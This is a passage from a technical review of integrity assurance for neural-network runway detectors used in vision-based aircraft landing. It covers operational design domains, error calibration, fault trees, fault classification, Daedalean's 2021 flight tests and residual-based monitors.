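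The designers defined the cone first and then generated images to fill it, but a third of the images that Dario and colleagues checked fell outside it. An error rate measured on the whole set therefore covers both permitted and forbidden conditions. Dario and colleagues discarded the 4,344 images outside the cone before training.

### Ranges from experts and ranges from data

An expert can usually give a sensible range for each parameter, but the relations between parameters are harder to specify. The LARD cone treats its six ranges as independent, so it includes an aircraft banked 10° and yawed 10° a few hundred metres from touchdown, which is not a stable approach.

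Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from recorded operations. They centre a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ on each recorded operating point, with a value of 1 at the point itself and less further away. The score of any new condition $x$ is

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

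which is close to 1 if $x$ is very near one recorded point or fairly near several. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. They set that threshold on records held back for the purpose, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If some records are known to lie outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the most influential bells until every one of those records scores below a fixed limit.

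Their aviation test used a collision-avoidance system rather than a landing camera, with 622,110 recorded points for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the true ODD, which was available for comparison. But with the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of valid records, the method recognised only 59 per cent of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal part, because the records did not cover large regions of the true ODD. Wrapping the tightest convex envelope around the data is simpler, but it makes the more dangerous error of accepting invalid conditions. The envelope accepted 55 per cent of test points from a region that the researchers had deliberately excluded, against 4 per cent for the bells.

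For a landing camera, that caution might be worth the lost coverage. The greater difficulty is that frequent conditions aren't necessarily safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a data-derived ODD includes unsafe conditions that occur in the records and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. Applied to LARD as published, their method would treat the 4,344 images outside the cone as normal. It also works only if someone logged the right parameters. LARD has no weather field, so no amount of its data could produce a limit on fog. Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert judgement, which seems the right use for it. Experts would still have to choose the parameters and rule out known dangers, while the data would show which combinations occur.

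### What regulators ask for in late 2026

EASA's framework requires developers to define an ODD for the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the network, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. The framework also calls for an operational domain for the whole system. Developers largely decide how to define both. The paper's 2025 preprint says that EASA gives no further guidance on these concepts, and it proposes a method to fill the gap. Dario and colleagues found that existing work doesn't agree on the terms to use. Some researchers set limits on the aircraft and its surroundings, such as position and weather, and others on properties of the image.

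The guidance is in a concept paper. EASA published the second issue in March 2024 and opened a ten-week consultation on a third in June 2026. The third issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers operations with no human present. The regulations are also still proposals. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the first proposed rules closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

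The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which set technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026. The committee had been aiming for June, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its slides for a meeting with the US regulator. The slides describe requirements on performance, data quality and process that developers set at system level, and give no separate rule for writing an ODD.

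The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in service, which suits a runway detector. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, which is for functions whose failure would be "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Misleading guidance close to the ground is normally classed as more severe than "major". A landing system could therefore use the standard only if the surrounding design, for example an independent monitor, justified giving the network a lower level than the landing function.

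### Why a normal image can still fail

Even a perfectly written ODD doesn't settle whether the network will get a particular image right. Dario and colleagues distinguish three overlapping sets of images:

- **The ODD:** every image that meets the written conditions.
- **The training distribution:** images of the kind that the network learned from.
- **The model scope:** images on which this particular network is correct.

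The paper places the training distribution wholly inside the operational design domain (ODD), because regulators advise developers to collect data that represents it. The paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees this, and the LARD dataset contained images outside the ODD until it was filtered. An image can also meet the ODD's written conditions but be unlike anything in the training set, and the network may or may not detect the runway correctly. The hardest case is an image inside both the ODD and the training distribution that still produces an error.

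Such images are not rare. Dario and colleagues trained a small detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all inside the cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a box that didn't match it. A box matched if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two covered. The detector failed on about 20 per cent of the images. The error rate calculated from their figures is 19.6 per cent inside the cone and 22.4 per cent outside it. Among images inside the cone that also passed a simple check for resemblance to the training data, the rate was still 19.5 per cent. A larger network or a looser matching criterion would lower all of these rates, but for this detector the edge of the cone is a very poor guide to where it works.

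Part of the reason is that the training images cover the cone thinly. Dividing each of its six ranges into just five steps gives 15,625 combinations, more than twice the number of training images, even without varying the runway or the landscape around it. Training also minimises the average error, so a network can score well overall and still be badly wrong on a few images. The cone's parameters describe only the flight, not how the runway looks in the image. From the same position, one runway may stand out sharply from the grass beside it while another almost blends in. Even changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can make the network fail. Dario and colleagues say that engineers can rarely find out why a network failed on an individual image of this kind.

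The model scope would be the ideal definition of normal, but nobody can write it down because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. The scope would also change each time developers retrained the network. Satellite receivers avoid this problem because they apply the same known formulas to every set of measurements, so nominal signals give a nominal position. For a network, engineers have to describe the errors statistically instead.

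### The error model for a corner

Valentin and colleagues assume that the error in each corner coordinate is Gaussian. The true position $y$ is scattered around the network's prediction $\mu$ in a bell curve, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ the network also predicts for each image. During training, where $y$ is known, the penalty for one coordinate is, apart from constants,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

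The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted $\sigma$, and the second penalises a large $\sigma$. For an error of 3 pixels, the penalty is 4.5 for a predicted $\sigma$ of 1 pixel and about 1.6 for a predicted $\sigma$ of 3 pixels. For an error of half a pixel, the penalties for the same two predictions are about 0.1 and 1.1. The average penalty is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the error.

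Valentin and colleagues model corner errors as Gaussian for two reasons. The errors come from many independent sources, such as camera noise and variations in lighting, and the sum of many independent effects tends towards a Gaussian. Gaussian errors are also easy to carry through to the position estimate. The first reason is weaker for integrity than for accuracy, because such sums approach a Gaussian fastest in the middle of the distribution, while integrity depends on the far tails.

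Before anyone relies on the model, tests must show that it is *calibrated*, meaning that errors occur as often as the predicted distributions imply. About 68 per cent should fall within one predicted standard deviation and 95 per cent within two. A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. For example, a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day is calibrated if that number matches the yearly average. Valentin and colleagues therefore also check *sharpness*, which for a Gaussian is how small the predicted standard deviations are.

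On LARD images, their network's typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel and its calibration was close to ideal, though slightly overconfident. They suggest widening every standard deviation by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. That makes the protection level roughly a fifth larger and the monitor less sensitive, because the same misplaced corner produces a squared residual about 30 per cent smaller.

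An integrity claim needs much stronger evidence of calibration than this, starting with the tails. Thys and colleagues allow a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the fault-free case, which corresponds to an error of about 5.5 standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues had 1,261 validation images with eight coordinates each. That gives about 10,000 errors, enough to check the curve out to roughly 3.9 standard deviations at best. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that an event has a probability below 4 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 75 million independent trials without the event.

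The model must also be calibrated separately for each kind of approach. Valentin and colleagues measured calibration over the whole validation set, where overconfidence at 5 km could cancel underconfidence at 1 km. Walter and colleagues' rule for WAAS forbids this averaging because the distance is observable.

The model treats errors at different corners as independent, and testing one coordinate at a time cannot show whether they are. The average of four independent 1-pixel errors has a standard deviation of half a pixel. If the four errors are perfectly correlated, it is a full pixel, so a solver that assumes independence would understate the uncertainty by half. Valentin and colleagues note that their monitor also gets worse as the errors become more correlated.

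Finally, the calibration has to hold on unfamiliar runways, and the published result probably overstates how well it does. Valentin and colleagues split the LARD images at random between training and validation. LARD has about 450 training images per runway, and Dario and colleagues warn that images of one runway are so alike that a random split leaks training data into the validation set. They split the images by runway instead. Valentin and colleagues also cropped each image to contain the entire runway, so their error model applies only after an earlier stage has found the runway correctly. They say that real images need further study.

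### Where noise ends and a fault begins

Research on vision-based landing has no agreed counterpart to the six-sigma boundary, so a corner predicted 5 pixels from its true position may be a large random error or a fault, depending on the definition used. Valentin and colleagues scale the residual by the predicted uncertainties and let the designer set the threshold from an acceptable rate of false alarms. Dario and colleagues ignore the uncertainties and use box overlap. They require 70 per cent overlap rather than the usual 50, so a detection they count as an error could be correct under another paper's definition.

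A common boundary is hard to set partly because the network itself predicts the standard deviation used to judge its errors. GBAS uses a standard deviation that engineers derive from measurements of the ionosphere. With a camera, the 5-pixel error is five standard deviations if the network predicted a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and fewer than two if it predicted 3. These predictions are least reliable on unfamiliar images, where Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be both highly confident and severely wrong.

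There may also be no clear boundary between normal errors and faults. If the far end of a runway has little contrast with the ground beyond it, the predicted corner might be off by 2 pixels in one image, 5 in the next and 20 in another, all for the same reason. Valentin and colleagues' monitor caught a 184 m misplacement that stood out clearly from the nominal cases, but an error a tenth of that size might not.

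The choice of boundary changes the integrity calculation. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴. If a fault means any coordinate error beyond four standard deviations, Gaussian noise alone makes a corner faulty with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the assumed rate. At six standard deviations, noise contributes only about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so practically every error beyond the boundary has another cause.

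The GBAS solution could also work for a runway detector. Engineers would count an error as noise if the widened Gaussian covers it, out to the multiple of sigma that the fault-free protection level uses, and count any larger error as a fault, regardless of its cause. They would then need evidence that errors follow the Gaussian out to five or six standard deviations, and a measured rate of larger errors.

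## Equipment, scene and model faults

The rate of large errors is much easier to estimate for some causes than for others. A manufacturer can run pressure sensors on a test bench until they fail. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (García Crespillo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a study of landing sites for air taxis, assumes that such sensors typically run 15,000 hours between failures, or about three failures per million approaches of 150 seconds. No bench test gives a comparable figure for a neural network that misplaces a corner in a clear image, because nothing in the system has broken.

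Engineers usually sort causes in a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides a permitted risk among them. Each branch has a risk budget, and someone has to prove that the failures on that branch stay within it. A failure's place in the tree therefore determines who is responsible for it.

### The Safran and ENAC risk tree

Thys and colleagues work at the French aerospace company Safran and at ENAC, France's civil aviation university. Their 2026 tree starts from an acceptable rate of 10⁻⁸ lost aircraft per approach. They assume ten incidents for every accident, which allows 10⁻⁷ incidents per approach, and split this equally between integrity and continuity. Pilots prevent some failures from becoming incidents. If one integrity failure in seven leads to an incident, the permitted integrity risk is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. For continuity the ratio is one in 2,000, because a crew that loses guidance in the last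 seconds can often continue by eye, while a crew with misleading guidance may not know that anything is wrong.

The next split is between onboard equipment and external causes. Equipment gets 10⁻⁷ per approach, and its manufacturer must show compliance through certification. External causes get 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the navigation system's monitor must keep them within that budget in flight. The two shares add up to slightly less than the total. The external calculation treats the equipment as perfect, and the monitor does not check for equipment failures.

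In satellite navigation, it is easy to separate faults on the aircraft from those outside it, because the receiver is on board and the signal comes from outside. For a camera, Thys and colleagues put two groups of failures on the aircraft side. The optical sensor can have calibration errors, lens defects or failed imaging elements. The image processing can suffer computing faults, bits flipped by radiation, mistakes in combining several cameras, and "feature detection errors". The observed scene, including the light and air between the runway and the camera, is outside the aircraft.

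The tree separates two effects of the scene on a measurement, photometric noise and bias. Photometric noise covers overexposure, motion blur, atmospheric disturbance and reflections from the runway. Thys and colleagues treat even very large noise as nominal, as a rare draw from the tail of the Gaussian. Biases count as faults. In the tree, they arise when the software detects a landmark that does not belong to the intended runway or matches a landmark to the wrong real-world coordinates. Weather that leaves the camera with nothing to measure is classed under continuity instead, and Thys and colleagues assume it affects one approach in 20.

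The satellite solution and the camera solution each get the full 2 × 10⁻⁷, because nobody knows in advance which one an approach will use. Within the camera's budget, Thys and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻⁸ to noise and the rest to faults, a split they call arbitrary. The article prints the fault share as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but this is almost certainly a misprint, since subtracting the noise share from 2 × 10⁻⁷ leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Safran's online summary of the conference paper behind the article, *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System*, gives no figures that could confirm the correction.

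Dividing the corrected share by the assumed rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ faults per approach gives the familiar limit of one missed fault in a thousand, whereas the printed share would allow only one in ten thousand. Thys and colleagues took a rate of 10⁻⁴ from an earlier study and raised it slightly to be cautious. They also assume that a fault, once present, lasts for the whole approach.

### Wrong measurements from working equipment

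Thys and colleagues state a core assumption for the aircraft branch: "In the absence of sensor or processing failures, the produced measurement would be correct." This assumption separates equipment failures from environmental effects, and it suits a satellite receiver, whose signal has a known structure.

Image software can break the assumption even without a neural network. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, ran a standard corner detector on a picture of a chessboard in uneven light. Nothing malfunctioned, but about half of the chessboard corners had visible location errors, and repeating the detection hardly changed the errors. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues trained failed on about a fifth of the images inside its approach cone. Those images were synthetic, so a dirty lens could not have caused the failures.

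Suppose a network places the far end of the correct runway 184 m too close, as happened in Valentin and colleagues' tests, even though the image is clear and the processor is working normally. This error fits none of the tree's entries. The aircraft branch includes feature detection errors only when abnormal behaviour in the processing chain causes them. The scene branch includes incorrect feature detection, but defines it as picking a landmark that is not on the intended runway. The error is also far too large to be noise, and the software has matched the corner to the correct coordinates.

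The monitor would still test for this error, because its fault hypothesis covers a bias in any landmark, whatever the cause. The gap affects the assumed fault rate. If 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ covers only the two biases in the scene branch, the network's own errors add to that rate, and the monitor would have to miss fewer than one fault in a thousand.

A coarser scheme avoids the gap by classifying faults by sensor rather than by cause. *IM-GIV* (2024) describes a system that combines satellite, inertial and camera data. It treats each of the three sensors as either faulty or not, which gives eight combinations, and assigns a share of the risk to six of them. A cracked lens and a wrongly located feature both count as vision faults. In one test, the researchers shifted every visual measurement by five pixels for 20 seconds. The software excluded the camera data, and the satellite and inertial data kept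 the position error almost unchanged. A backup camera lacks this protection because it takes over when the satellite service is already out.

### Sorting by origin

Dependability engineering, the study of how systems can keep working safely despite faults, sorts faults by where they come from. *Development faults* enter while people design or build the system. *Physical faults* affect the hardware. *Interaction faults* come from outside while the system is in use. Dario and colleagues apply these classes to runway detection. In this scheme, when a network runs correctly but gives a wrong answer, the cause is usually a development fault for which the developer is responsible, because the way developers built and trained the network led to the error.

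A development fault in ordinary software is typically a wrong instruction that a programmer can find and correct. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for software engineering. An *error* is a mistaken human action or an erroneous state of the system, a *fault* is the form it takes in the software, and a *failure* is the system's inability to perform within specified limits. The 184 m misplacement is a failure in this sense if it exceeds a specified limit. But it is hard to say which of the network's many parameters contain the fault, or which human action was the mistake, since the training may have done exactly what its designers intended.

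The same paper warns that these terms vary between standards. In satellite navigation, for example, a fault is a property of the measurement. Bruvik and colleagues follow that usage when they call any departure from the Gaussian error model a fault, so they can classify the misplaced corner as a fault without knowing its cause. This definition is enough to design a monitor, but someone still has to find out how often such departures occur, and the evidence for that depends on the cause.

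Dario and colleagues found that most faults in the dependability scheme do not correspond to any identifiable set of images. They therefore sort the images themselves into *data threats*, images that could make the network fail, and match each kind to a monitor:

- **Images outside the ODD.** These usually amount to interaction faults. A monitor can apply fixed rules to data from other sensors, such as the aircraft's position and attitude, and engineers can verify and certify such rules.
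- **Images inside the ODD but unlike the training data.** The weakness here comes from development, for example a training set that covers the ODD incompletely. A monitor can compare properties such as brightness with their usual range in the training images.
- **Familiar images that the network still gets wrong.** The cause may be a development fault, a physical fault or a subtle interaction fault, such as an image that someone has altered to mislead the network. A monitor has to examine the network's internal values or its output, because the image itself gives no warning.

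An image often doesn't show what caused its defects. Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on images degraded by changed brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or noise, which they chose to represent both external conditions and hardware problems. A badly focused lens and a patch of mist may blur a runway similarly, but the Safran and ENAC tree assigns responsibility for the lens to the manufacturer and for the mist to the navigation monitor.

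### Sorting by processing stage

Zhu and colleagues ask instead where in the processing an error first appears. Their scheme has four stages:

1. **Image intensity:** the brightness values are wrong, for example because of overexposure or motion blur.
2. **Feature location:** the software puts a feature in the wrong place in the image.
3. **Association:** the software matches a feature to the wrong real-world coordinates.
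4. **Pose estimation:** the solver computes a wrong position, even if its inputs are good.

Errors can pass from one stage to the next, but they can also start at any stage. In one simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a solver given five perfectly measured and correctly matched points settled on the wrong position when it started from a poor initial guess. The residual at such a false solution can be nearly as small as at the true one, so a residual check may not catch it. The Safran and ENAC tree has no obvious place for this failure either.

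Association errors also require a different mathematical model. The usual fault hypotheses add an unknown error to each faulty measurement, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe a wrong match as a reordering of the points. Four corners can be matched to four sets of coordinates in 24 ways, only one of which is correct. The computed position can be badly wrong even when all four corner positions are accurate to within a pixel.

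The two schemes classify overexposure and motion blur differently. Thys and colleagues count both as nominal noise. Zhu and colleagues show that overexposure can move the apparent edges of features, and that motion blur can shift a whole set of corners in a similar direction. Because these errors are consistent with one another, the residual may stay small. Zhu and colleagues' treatment is safer because the nominal model assumes independent errors. They recommend checking the image itself, since a simple test of overall brightness can reveal a change in exposure.

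This scheme excludes networks that go straight from an image to a position, because Zhu and colleagues know of no tools that could guarantee their integrity. It does cover networks that only find features, although they consider the size of these networks' errors an open problem. A runway keypoint network combines the location and association stages, because it outputs a position already labelled "near left corner". If that position is on the edge of a taxiway, engineers could call it a badly located corner or an accurately located wrong feature.

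García Crespillo and colleagues used the four-stage scheme to design a camera system for air taxis, and divided its integrity budget among the processing steps. To quantify the remaining error, they required processing that engineers can interpret, so they chose painted markers with surveyed positions over deep learning. Their approach requires painting and surveying markers at every landing site.

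### Who has to prove what

If engineers count the error of a correctly running network as an equipment fault, the manufacturer has to keep the combined probability of that error and all other equipment failures within the aircraft's limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. The monitor does not count towards meeting this limit, because the tree does not use it for equipment. To prove such a rate with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the manufacturer would need about 30 million independent approaches without a dangerous error. Redundancy helps much less than usual, because three copies of the same network looking at nearly the same view are likely to make the same mistake. Thys and colleagues argue that optical sensors, by contrast, fail at random and independently, so spare sensors can cover for a broken one.

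Counting a network error as a scene fault requires the monitor to catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, which allows the network itself to be much less reliable. But this approach needs a fault rate, and cameras have no long operating record to support one. Retraining the network can change the rate for the same runways in the same light, so the rate is not a property of the scene. The scene branch also assumes perfect equipment, which is a strange premise for a calculation that includes the network's mistakes.

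The remaining option is to treat *model faults* as a separate class. In a model fault, the equipment works as specified and conditions are inside the ODD, but the measurement falls outside the nominal error model. The developer would measure how often this happens on runways kept out of the training set, and the navigation engineers would show that the monitor catches the resulting errors.

Dividing Thys and colleagues' fault share equally between scene and model faults gives each 8 × 10⁻⁸. If the monitor misses one fault in a thousand, model faults may occur on up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches. Proving that rate takes about 37,000 independent approaches without a model fault, which is a large but conceivable test programme. The calculation holds only if the monitor catches 999 in a thousand of this network's errors. A network that locks on to the wrong runway can produce four consistent corners,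 which a residual check would accept.

A separate class seems the best of the three options, because it assigns each piece of evidence to the people who can produce it. It needs a rule for mixed cases, such as poor light that only a weak network would misread. One workable rule is to check for the faults in a fixed order. A failure is an equipment fault if the equipment or its conventional software malfunctioned, a scene fault if the equipment worked but the conditions were outside the ODD, and a model fault otherwise. Developers could reclassify model faults as scene faults by narrowing the ODD, for instance by excluding low sun. But the system would then be unavailable whenever the sun was low, and would need a reliable way to recognise that condition in flight.

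The table applies each scheme to eight failures, and its last column uses the order of checks above. Where the papers do not discuss a failure, the entry follows from their definitions.

| Failure | Safran and ENAC tree | Dependability | Processing stage | Equipment, scene or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera mount shifts, so the calibration is wrong | Aircraft: optical sensor | Physical | Pose estimation | Equipment |
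| Radiation flips a bit in the processor | Aircraft: image processing | Physical | Any | Equipment |
| The solver settles on a wrong position from correct corners | No clear entry | Development | Pose estimation | Equipment (conventional software) |
| Fog hides the runway completely | External: loss of continuity | Interaction | Image intensity | Scene |
| Low sun overexposes the image and shifts the corners | External: nominal noise | Interaction if the ODD excludes low sun, otherwise development | Image intensity | Scene if the ODD excludes low sun, otherwise model |
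| The network misplaces a corner of the correct runway in a clear image | No clear entry | Development | Feature location | Model |
| The network picks a parallel runway | External: incorrect feature detection | Interaction if the ODD excludes parallel runways, otherwise development | Association | Scene if the ODD excludes parallel runways, otherwise model |
| The network swaps the left and right corners | External: incorrect association | Development | Association | Model |

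## Missed runways and misplaced corner points

The one-in-five failure rate that Dario and colleagues measured combines missed runways with badly placed boxes. A model's failure rate is useful only if it separates such faults, because a missed runway leaves the crew without guidance, while a misplaced box may steer them off the path.

### Three outcomes behind one score

A runway detector can go wrong in three ways:

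- **Missed runway:** the runway is in view, but the network reports nothing.
- **False detection:** the network reports a runway where there is a road, a river or some other object.
- **Misplaced corner:** the network finds the right runway but puts one or more of its corners in the wrong place.

Standard scoring makes these outcomes hard to tell apart. A detection outside a set tolerance counts as false, and the runway it should have matched counts as missed, so one badly placed box adds to both totals. Inside the tolerance, a misplaced corner counts as correct. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) uses one measure that accepts a corner if its error is below about 4 per cent of the square root of the area of the runway's bounding box. For the example aircraft 2 km out, with the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated, the box measures about 184 by 232 pixels.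 A corner could therefore be 8 pixels out of place and still pass, although that is a gross fault when the noise is 1 pixel.

The Swiss company Daedalean took a more useful approach for a landing system it tested with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The project report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), calls for separate limits on false detections per flight hour, on the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a given time, and on interruptions in tracking. It also calls for a limit on the probability that the output remains marked as valid while the guidance error exceeds a set value, a measure close to integrity risk.

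Whether an outcome threatens continuity or integrity depends on what the system does next.

| Outcome | If guidance stops | If guidance carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Missed runway | Continuity is lost, or the system never becomes available | Integrity is at risk, because the position comes from old images |
| False detection | Continuity is lost if the system cannot settle on a runway | Integrity is at risk, because the position is relative to the wrong object |
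| Misplaced corner | Continuity is lost when the monitor rejects the images | Integrity is at risk if the position error can exceed the alert limit |

For a pilot flying in clear daylight, Balduzzi and colleagues rate lost guidance as minor, even without a warning, and wrong guidance without a warning as major. For an aircraft landing itself, they rate lost guidance without a warning as hazardous and wrong guidance without a warning as catastrophic because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The milder ratings assume that the pilot can see the runway. A Category I crew in cloud cannot see it until near 200 feet, so its situation is closer to that of the self-landing aircraft.

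### Guidance on stale estimates

Designers rarely stop guidance at the first missed frame, because isolated misses are common. Daedalean's tracker drops a runway only after the network has missed it on a set number of consecutive frames. If the network misses the runway on a fraction $p$ of frames, independently each time, the probability of losing it during $N$ frames is roughly

$$N(1-p)\,p^{k}$$

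where $k$ is the number of consecutive misses allowed. At six frames per second, a five-minute track has 1,800 frames. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, the probability of losing the runway is about 1.6 per cent for $k=5$ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for $k=10$. Waiting less than a second longer makes an interruption 100,000 times less likely.

Missed detections reduce integrity because, while the runway is missing, the system's Kalman filter extrapolates the aircraft's position from a model of a normal descent, without using the pilot's control inputs. If the aircraft sinks 1.5 m/s faster than the model predicts, the height error grows by 2.5 m over ten frames and would reach a 10 m alert limit in about seven seconds. Inertial sensors would slow this growth, but the stated uncertainty still has to rise at least as fast as the error could. Otherwise the protection level stays below the alert limit while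 the error grows past it, and the system outputs hazardous misleading information.

The formula also probably underestimates how often long runs of misses occur, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. Daedalean used a second network to measure the runway's geometry once the detector had found it. Balduzzi and colleagues found that this network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. If misses persist in the same way, the probability of ten in a row is far higher than 10⁻¹⁰. A designer can allow for longer runs by extrapolating for longer, but the aircraft then relies on stale estimates for longer. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a complete safety assessment would have to include the correlation.

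Requiring several consecutive detections before the tracker locks on works well against random false detections. If the network makes a random false detection on 10 per cent of frames, and the tracker requires five in a row within the same 1 per cent of the image, the probability of a false lock is (0.1 × 0.01)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. But a road that resembles a runway in one frame will probably resemble it in the next, so the rule gives little protection against that kind of error.

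### The flight tests of March 2021

Daedalean demonstrated its prototype to FAA staff in Florida on 31 March 2021, using a Cessna 182 with a camera under the wing. The report's summary counts eighteen approaches over two flights, while its appendix plots twenty. The prototype's detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, and the monitor for out-of-distribution inputs (images unlike the training data) was not yet ready. The appendix describes these problems:

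| Problem | Approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System lost the runway briefly, mostly in sharp manoeuvres | 3 | Tracking resumed after a short gap |
| Several runways in view and no lock on the intended one | 1 | No guidance |
| Track established outside the runway | 2 | Wrong guidance |
| Wrong runway size in the database | 2 | Wrong height and distance, correct angles |

The main text numbers the approaches differently and mentions two, rather than one, where the system failed to lock on because a parallel runway was also in view. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway.

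The brief losses and the failure to lock on were continuity problems. The two tracks outside the runway were more serious because the system gave guidance based on them. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version, with its monitor working, easily recognises this situation and gives no guidance. They attribute the false detections mostly to a lack of training data and to a confidence threshold set low to avoid misses.

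Two failures with an unfinished prototype are weak evidence of how often a finished system would fail. Even twenty approaches without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The camera alone cannot reveal the database error. Daedalean's system used the runway's known width to set the scale, so a width that is 5 per cent too large makes the estimated height and distance 5 per cent too large. For the example aircraft, that is about 5 m in height and 100 m in distance. The geometry network also produced exactly six image parameters for the six unknowns of the pose, so any output fits some pose perfectly and leaves no residual to check. Daedalean instead used disagreement among four separately trained networks as a sign of possible error.

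The second flight began shortly before sunset. On its first approach to runway 23 at Sebastian, for which Daedalean had little training data, the system locked on at about 1.4 nautical miles. This distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. At the final landing, in light well below the system's stated limits, the detector did not detect the runway. FAA pilots noted that they could see a runway in the evening when the system could not.

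Little comparable flight evidence has been published since. *Eclipse Flight Tests Daedalean Visual Awareness System* (Thurber, 2024) reports early tests in an Eclipse 550 jet, but these tested the detection of other aircraft, and landing guidance was planned for later. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an expanded LARD dataset, studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

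More flying would not fill the whole gap, because test crews cannot freely introduce rare failures or repeat them systematically. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this limitation in *PASS* as their reason for building a simulator for integrity research. A simulator can repeat a failure as often as needed, but researchers then have to show that the simulated errors match those in real images.

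### Why four corners allow only one fault

In the fault hypotheses that Bruvik and colleagues, of Stanford University and Airbus, apply to misplaced corners, the errors of the keypoints in the faulty set $S$ can take any size and direction. The measurements are then

$$z = H\beta + v + A_S\,\delta_S$$

Here $z$ contains the differences between the measured pixel coordinates and those expected from a trial pose, each divided by its standard deviation. The vector $\beta$ is the correction to that pose, and $H$ converts it into pixel shifts. The noise is $v$, the unknown fault is $\delta_S$, and $A_S$ assigns the fault to the coordinates of the keypoints in $S$.

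The limit on faults follows from counting. Each keypoint supplies two coordinates, so $n$ keypoints supply $2n$. If $|S|$ keypoints are faulty, $2(n-|S|)$ good coordinates remain, and these must be enough to determine the $m$ unknowns:

$$2(n-|S|)\ge m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |S|\le n-\frac{m}{2}$$

With four corners and six unknowns, the limit is $4-3=1$.

When both far corners are wrong, the two near corners supply only four correct coordinates. These cannot determine the six unknowns of the pose, so many poses fit them. If the misplaced far corners land where one of the wrong poses would put them, all four corners fit that pose and the residual is zero.

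When a single corner is faulty, the monitor can detect the fault but can't identify which corner is wrong. Any three corners have six coordinates, just enough to fit some pose exactly, so leaving out each of the four corners in turn gives four perfect fits. The system therefore has to discard the whole image, which reduces continuity. A fifth keypoint would usually let the monitor identify the faulty one, although Bruvik and colleagues leave that step to future work.

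To turn a hypothesis into a protection level, they look for the fault that moves the position most for the smallest residual. The bound along axis $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PL}_j = \bar\lambda\,\max_S g_{S,j} + k\,\sigma_j$$

The slope $g_{S,j}$ is the position error, in metres, that the worst fault causes for each standard deviation it adds to the residual. The factor $\bar\lambda$ is the residual size at which the monitor detects faults often enough. The last term covers ordinary noise, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the position estimate.

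Bruvik and colleagues use a budget of 10⁻⁵ and assume a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint. These values allow a four-corner monitor to miss about one fault in 80, which makes $\bar\lambda$ about 7 and $k$ about 4.6. In this calculation, the monitor catches a corner fault reliably enough only if the fault shifts the residual by at least about seven standard deviations.

### What the residual test caught

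Valentin and colleagues tried the residual test on their 1,261 validation images from LARD. The squared residuals for the network's ordinary predictions closely followed the distribution that theory predicts for Gaussian noise. They then recalculated the residual for every image as if the network had put the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The altered cases were clearly separated from the ordinary ones, though the researchers give no detection rate for a particular threshold. The cropped images always contained the runway, so the test could not cover missed runways or false detections.

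The 184 m error moves both far corners, and the counting rule does not guarantee that a test using four corners will detect a fault in two of them. Other errors in the same two corners could fit a wrong pose and so pass the test.

Detection also depends on the view. For the example aircraft 2 km from a 3 km runway, moving the far end 184 m closer shifts the far corners about 6 pixels down the image and 1.4 pixels outwards. A small change in estimated height and pitch accounts for the downward shift, but the outward shift leaves a residual of about two standard deviations. This is well below the threshold of 4.8 that corresponds to Bruvik and colleagues' false-alarm budget, so the monitor would usually accept the image, although the resulting height error would be only about 3 m.

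### Adding keypoints or supplying attitude

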